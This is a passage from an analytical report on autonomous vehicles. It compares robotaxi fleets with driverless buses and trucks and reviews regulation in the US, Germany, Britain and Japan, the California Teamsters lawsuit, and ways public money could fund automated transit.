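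Under the usual terms, a dismissed transit worker is entitled to an allowance based on previous pay, minus earnings from other work. It lasts for as long as the worker had been employed, up to six years. For a driver on the average $60,280, that could cost the agency up to about $360,000, so an agency that used a federal grant to replace drivers would have a strong reason to wait for them to leave. If 8% left each year and the agency hired no new drivers, their number would halve in just over eight years. During that time, the agency would have to delay much of the saving or use its remaining drivers to run extra buses.

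## Why cars were deployed first, and what law and public money could change

Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). In summer 2026, Aurora and Kodiak's customers together had about 60 driverless heavy trucks, and Tampere's driverless buses had 12 seats each.

### The robotaxi fleets

More than half of Waymo's cars are in California. Herger (2026) reports Bloomberg's September estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*: over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. Hubbard (2026) calculates from the state regulator's data, in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, that the California cars completed about 357,000 rides a week in September. That is roughly 24 a day per car. Waymo's national total in February was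 over 400,000 rides a week. The October fleet would complete about 680,000 a week if cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, but cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy.

| Operator | Vehicles | Scale of service |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 in October 2026 | 15 American cities |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 | Target of 3,500 by the end of the year |
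| WeRide | Over 1,800 at the end of July 2026 | More than 60 cities in 13 countries |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | No comparable count | 30 cities, 34 million km in the third quarter of 2026 |

The Pony figures come from Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock-exchange filing, and the WeRide figures from Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026). Apollo Go is China's largest operator, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go reported a peak of about 250,000 rides a week in October 2025. For the latest quarter, *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) gives no number of rides, but it puts Apollo Go's distance at about 21 million miles, while Waymo drove 33 million in California alone.

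### Why companies chose cars

Going by government employment and pay figures, American employers pay transit and intercity bus drivers about $9.6 billion a year in wages and heavy-truck drivers about $123 billion. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $8.2 billion a year at that rate. A supplier that automated all transit and intercity buses and kept half of the drivers' wages would take in $4.8 billion a year. The bus market is too small to repay an effort on Waymo's scale, so a private company would start there only if it could borrow most of the technology from elsewhere.

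For a while trucks brought in more money than robotaxis, so market size doesn't explain why they are behind. Pony's trucks brought in $22.4 million in 2022 and its robotaxis $9.0 million, according to Huxiu. In 2024 the figures were $40.4 million and $7.3 million. Trucking revenue helped keep the company going while it developed its cars. 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 robotaxis supplied about 40% of Pony's revenue, and that both Pony and WeRide were still losing money.

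Trucks fell behind cars mostly because mistakes at motorway speed are so dangerous and developers needed backup brakes and steering that truck makers didn't yet sell. Funding then widened the gap. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The February round was about two thousand times the cost of the Forth Bridge bus trial.

Cars are also cheaper to experiment with. A hundred ordinary buses at $500,000 each would cost a developer $50 million before it added any sensors. Car factories can build the same model for every city, and large orders bring down the price of the equipment. Huxiu reports that the parts for Pony's latest driving kit cost 70% less than before. American transit agencies buy only a few thousand full-size buses a year, in many configurations.

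A robotaxi company can also choose where it operates and suspend service when something goes wrong. Waymo took its cars off motorways for more than two months in 2026. Hubbard estimates that its California rides in July and August ran about 9% below June's level, then reached a record in September once motorway trips had resumed. In one week of October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A transit agency whose software struggled with one junction would still have to get passengers past it, and closing the route for ten weeks would leave people stranded.

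Public purchasing is slower even when nothing goes wrong. An agency has to write a specification, find the money, invite bids and defend its choice to the losing bidders. It keeps each bus for about twelve years, so in a normal year it replaces only about a twelfth of its fleet. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo hoped to double its fleet in ten weeks, reaching 8,000 cars by the end of 2026.

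### Were cars the right place to learn?

Defenders of deploying cars first can reply that the driving software had to be developed on some vehicle, and that a light car in a mild climate was the safest and cheapest choice. Passengers and investors paid for that development. The public now has a long safety record from city streets that no bus or truck developer could have afforded to build.

This is a good reply for buses, because a bus meets the same cyclists and junctions as a robotaxi. Waymo's data on remote help are also relevant to the cost of a driverless bus. In the third quarter, its staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or once every 206 miles. A Munich bus, which averages 18 km/h, would take over 18 hours to drive that far. If bus software needed help equally often per mile, an operator watching five buses would get a request about every 3.7 hours. A bus would surely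 need more help, since its operator also has to deal with passengers and Waymo's count covers only stops. Even so, five buses per operator seems a cautious estimate.

Pony told investors that its training method lets its software generalise between robotaxis and trucks, and the company has a driverless light truck in production. But Pony is promoting its own product, and a light truck handles much more like a car than a loaded articulated truck does. Simulation built for cars should partly carry over to buses. Baidu's new system can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day with artificial camera and lidar data, but a bus developer would have to regenerate those data for sensors mounted higher and further apart, and model a vehicle that brakes and turns differently.

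Aurora and Kodiak deployed driverless trucks without first running a robotaxi service, which suggests that cars did not have to come first everywhere. Waymo, which had the best self-driving cars, gave up on trucks. Motorway driving seems to need its own long period of development.

The reply also justifies only the order of deployment so far. If robotaxis were the place to learn, the case for leaving buses until later weakens as robotaxis improve. WeRide already sells both robotaxis and a small self-driving bus, which it has run without a safety driver on a fixed loop at a Singapore resort since 2025. Running a small bus on resort roads is very different from running a full-size one in Gothenburg, but WeRide's example shows that a robotaxi company can enter the bus market at little extra cost when a customer asks.

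### Federal rules for driverless trucks

American federal rules don't require a human in the cab of a Level 4 truck, but some require tasks that only a human can do. If a truck stops on a motorway or its shoulder, the driver has ten minutes to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided road they go 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. At 65 mph, the furthest triangle gives an approaching driver about two extra seconds of warning. Near a bend or the top of a hill, the driver must put a triangle up to 500 feet back, which gives up to about five seconds. A light on the truck can't replace that triangle where the bend or hill hides the truck.

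Waymo and Aurora asked in 2023 for a five-year exemption that would let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in December 2024 because it wasn't satisfied that beacons would be as safe. Aurora went to court. In October 2025 the agency granted a waiver that allowed the beacons. By law such a waiver lasts at most three months, so companies need repeated waivers, a longer exemption or a new rule. Which of these now applies is unconfirmed. The question matters most for trucks with nobody aboard, because an observer in the truck can put out triangles.

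States set most of the other rules. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, which is a large part of why two companies from Pennsylvania and California do so much of their work there. A 2025 law added a requirement for state authorisation.

### California and the Teamsters

Until 28 April 2026, California banned tests on public roads of any autonomous vehicle over 10,000 pounds, including full-size buses as well as trucks. In August, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued its first heavy-vehicle permits, to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Kodiak soon had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Its chief executive, Don Burnette, called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge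 Rules*).

The current permits require a safety driver behind the wheel and bar the trucks from testing on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less unless they are going directly from one place to another. Companies can apply later to test and deploy trucks without a driver, which the Teamsters oppose, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

The union's California branch sued on 5 August, days before the DMV granted the permits, and asked a court in Alameda County to repeal the regulations. It argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and didn't properly weigh the danger to other road users. If the union wins, the DMV might have to do the analysis and adopt the rules again, which would delay the companies but wouldn't settle whether the trucks are safe. No ruling was known by early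 December.

The claim about economic effects has some merit. California requires a full assessment of any rule likely to have an economic impact of more than $50 million a year, which is roughly what 840 heavy-truck drivers earn at average pay. Testing with safety drivers falls far short of that threshold, but wide deployment would easily exceed it, so the strength of the claim may depend on which of the two the state had to assess.

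The union's job figures are harder to accept. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports a union estimate that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs, while *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (Carscoops, 2026) gives half that number. There were only 528,000 long-haul drivers in the whole country according to the federal government's economic study, so the higher figure would be about three-quarters of them.

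In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the union's course obstructionist. That seems unfair, since the union is suing to make an agency follow its own procedures, though it also wants a person in every truck. In *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, DiFeliciantonio (2026) expects the dispute to force the next governor to choose between organised labour and the technology industry.

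### The law on driverless buses

Norway's permit in Stavanger covers one route. Other countries have more general rules, and several already allow more than their bus operators can do.

| Country | What the rules allow | Who must be on board |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Regular Level 4 service in approved areas | Nobody, but a supervisor must watch from elsewhere |
| Britain | Pilot services under a special permit | Nobody, if the permit allows it |
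| Japan | Level 4 service with local permission | Nobody, but a supervisor must watch from elsewhere |
| United States | Depends on the state | Depends on the state, but passengers can ask staff for help with wheelchairs |

Germany has had a law on Level 4 vehicles since 2021. A manufacturer first needs a permit for the vehicle from the federal motor authority. The state government then approves the operating area, and the owner registers the vehicle for use there. A "technical supervisor", who may be in a control centre, must be able to approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off.

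Five years later, Germany's association of private bus companies visited Burgdorf, near Hanover, to see what it called the country's first automated scheduled bus in test operation, according to the Deutsches Verbände Forum's *Automatisiertes Fahren im ÖPNV*. At most, it was the first of its size, because a small automated shuttle began running in Bad Birnbach, Bavaria, in 2017. Still, something other than the law has held German buses back.

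In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created permits for automated passenger services. Ministers brought that part forward to spring 2026 so that companies could pilot services without a safety driver before the rest of the Act takes effect in 2027. Where a public authority has franchised the buses, a company needs that authority's consent to run a bus-like service. A robotaxi company needs consent from the body that licenses taxis. Permit holders must also report on how they serve disabled and older passengers. The permits have not yet affected passengers on the Cambridge buses, which still have safety drivers.

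Japan legalised Level 4 services in April 2023, and small vehicles began running under the new law in the town of Eiheiji that May. Larger buses still have a driver on board. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* that the economy ministry plans to begin a trial of such buses in the 2027 fiscal year, which starts in April. The ministry invited applications until 29 July from bus operators, vehicle makers and developers of remote monitoring. The trial will automate both driving and passenger assistance, including the doors and destination displays. British trials left most of that assistance to staff on board, so they provided little evidence about how to run buses without staff.

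American transit agencies face two federal obstacles that robotaxi companies mostly avoid. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires new buses on public routes to have a ramp or lift and a place to secure a wheelchair, and it requires staff to help passengers use them on request. Tampere's buses have no ramp, so they couldn't be used on these routes. An agency that doesn't want to pay for an attendant needs equipment that secures a wheelchair without staff help.

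The other obstacle is the Buy America rule. When an agency buys buses with federal money, more than 70% of the value of the parts must be American, and the manufacturer must assemble the buses in the United States. Karsan builds the Stavanger bus in Turkey. Federal grants typically cover about 80% of the price of a new bus, so an agency that bought an imported one without a waiver would give up about $400,000 on a $500,000 vehicle. Waymo buys its cars with private money, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The rule protects factory jobs, but in a market this small it may leave American agencies with at most two suppliers of automated buses.

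### What public money could buy

Governments have mostly paid for trials like the Forth Bridge service, which ended when its funding did and never tested what a bus costs to run without staff. They would learn more if they held back part of the grant until the bus ran without a safety driver and the bus company published how many buses each remote operator watched. Few projects are set up this way, presumably because some would then fail in public.

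Transit agencies can address the small market for automated buses by buying them jointly. If it costs $100 million to adapt a driving system to a city bus, spreading that cost over 100 buses adds $1 million to the price of each, while spreading it over 2,000 adds only $50,000. About a dozen American agencies formed the Automated Bus Consortium in 2019, planning to buy 75 to 100 full-size automated buses and start running them in 2021 or 2022. The fleet was not running by then because no manufacturer had a bus ready to sell, and the order was too small to persuade a manufacturer to develop one. Agencies would do better to agree on a common specification first and commit to buying only when a bus has passed an agreed test.

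An agency can also pay a bus company for each hour of service it delivers and let the company choose the technology. London has bought its bus services by competitive contract since 1985. Costs fell, partly because the companies paid drivers less, and savings from automation might also come from lower pay. No city has yet used such a contract to bring in a large driverless fleet.

Under a contract like this, the company would pay when the software failed, and it would probably keep spare drivers. In the earlier example with British wages, a driverless bus saved £6.40 an hour. One spare driver at £17.10 an hour for every 2.7 buses would cancel the saving. Companies would therefore automate only when the system was reliable enough to do without most of the spare drivers, and the public wouldn't have to judge when the system had reached that point.

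Agencies could instead hire robotaxis to take people to stations or replace the emptiest bus routes. Arlington, Texas, added automated cars from May Mobility to its on-demand public service in 2021, with safety drivers and a vehicle for wheelchair users. The city kept them after the first federal grant ended, which is encouraging but doesn't show that driverless cars would save an agency money.

Chinese companies expanding abroad could suit this kind of contract because they usually supply the driving technology and let local partners own the cars. A transit agency or its contractor could be the partner, and could then set the fares, limit empty driving and insist on cars with ramps. But an agency that closes its bus routes could lose its drivers and depots, leaving it with only one supplier to bargain with when the contract ends. Short contracts and a right to the trip data would reduce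 this risk.

The argument for charging vehicles to use roads is that each one adds to congestion. Such a charge would favour buses without the government having to pick a technology. It can also fund them. New York's transport authority expected the city's charge to raise around $500 million for public transport in its first year. San Francisco has a tax that applies more directly to robotaxis. Since 2020 it has taken 3.25% of the fare for a solo ride and 1.5% for a shared one, including rides in driverless cars. But the tax misses miles driven without passengers, because they earn no fares. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second.

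A charge per mile would apply to those cars. At about 13.7 cents a mile, the federal estimate of average congestion costs, Waymo would have owed $4.6 million for the quarter, or $1.12 a ride, including 54 cents for empty driving. To reduce traffic much, a city would also have to charge human drivers, who still cause nearly all of the congestion.
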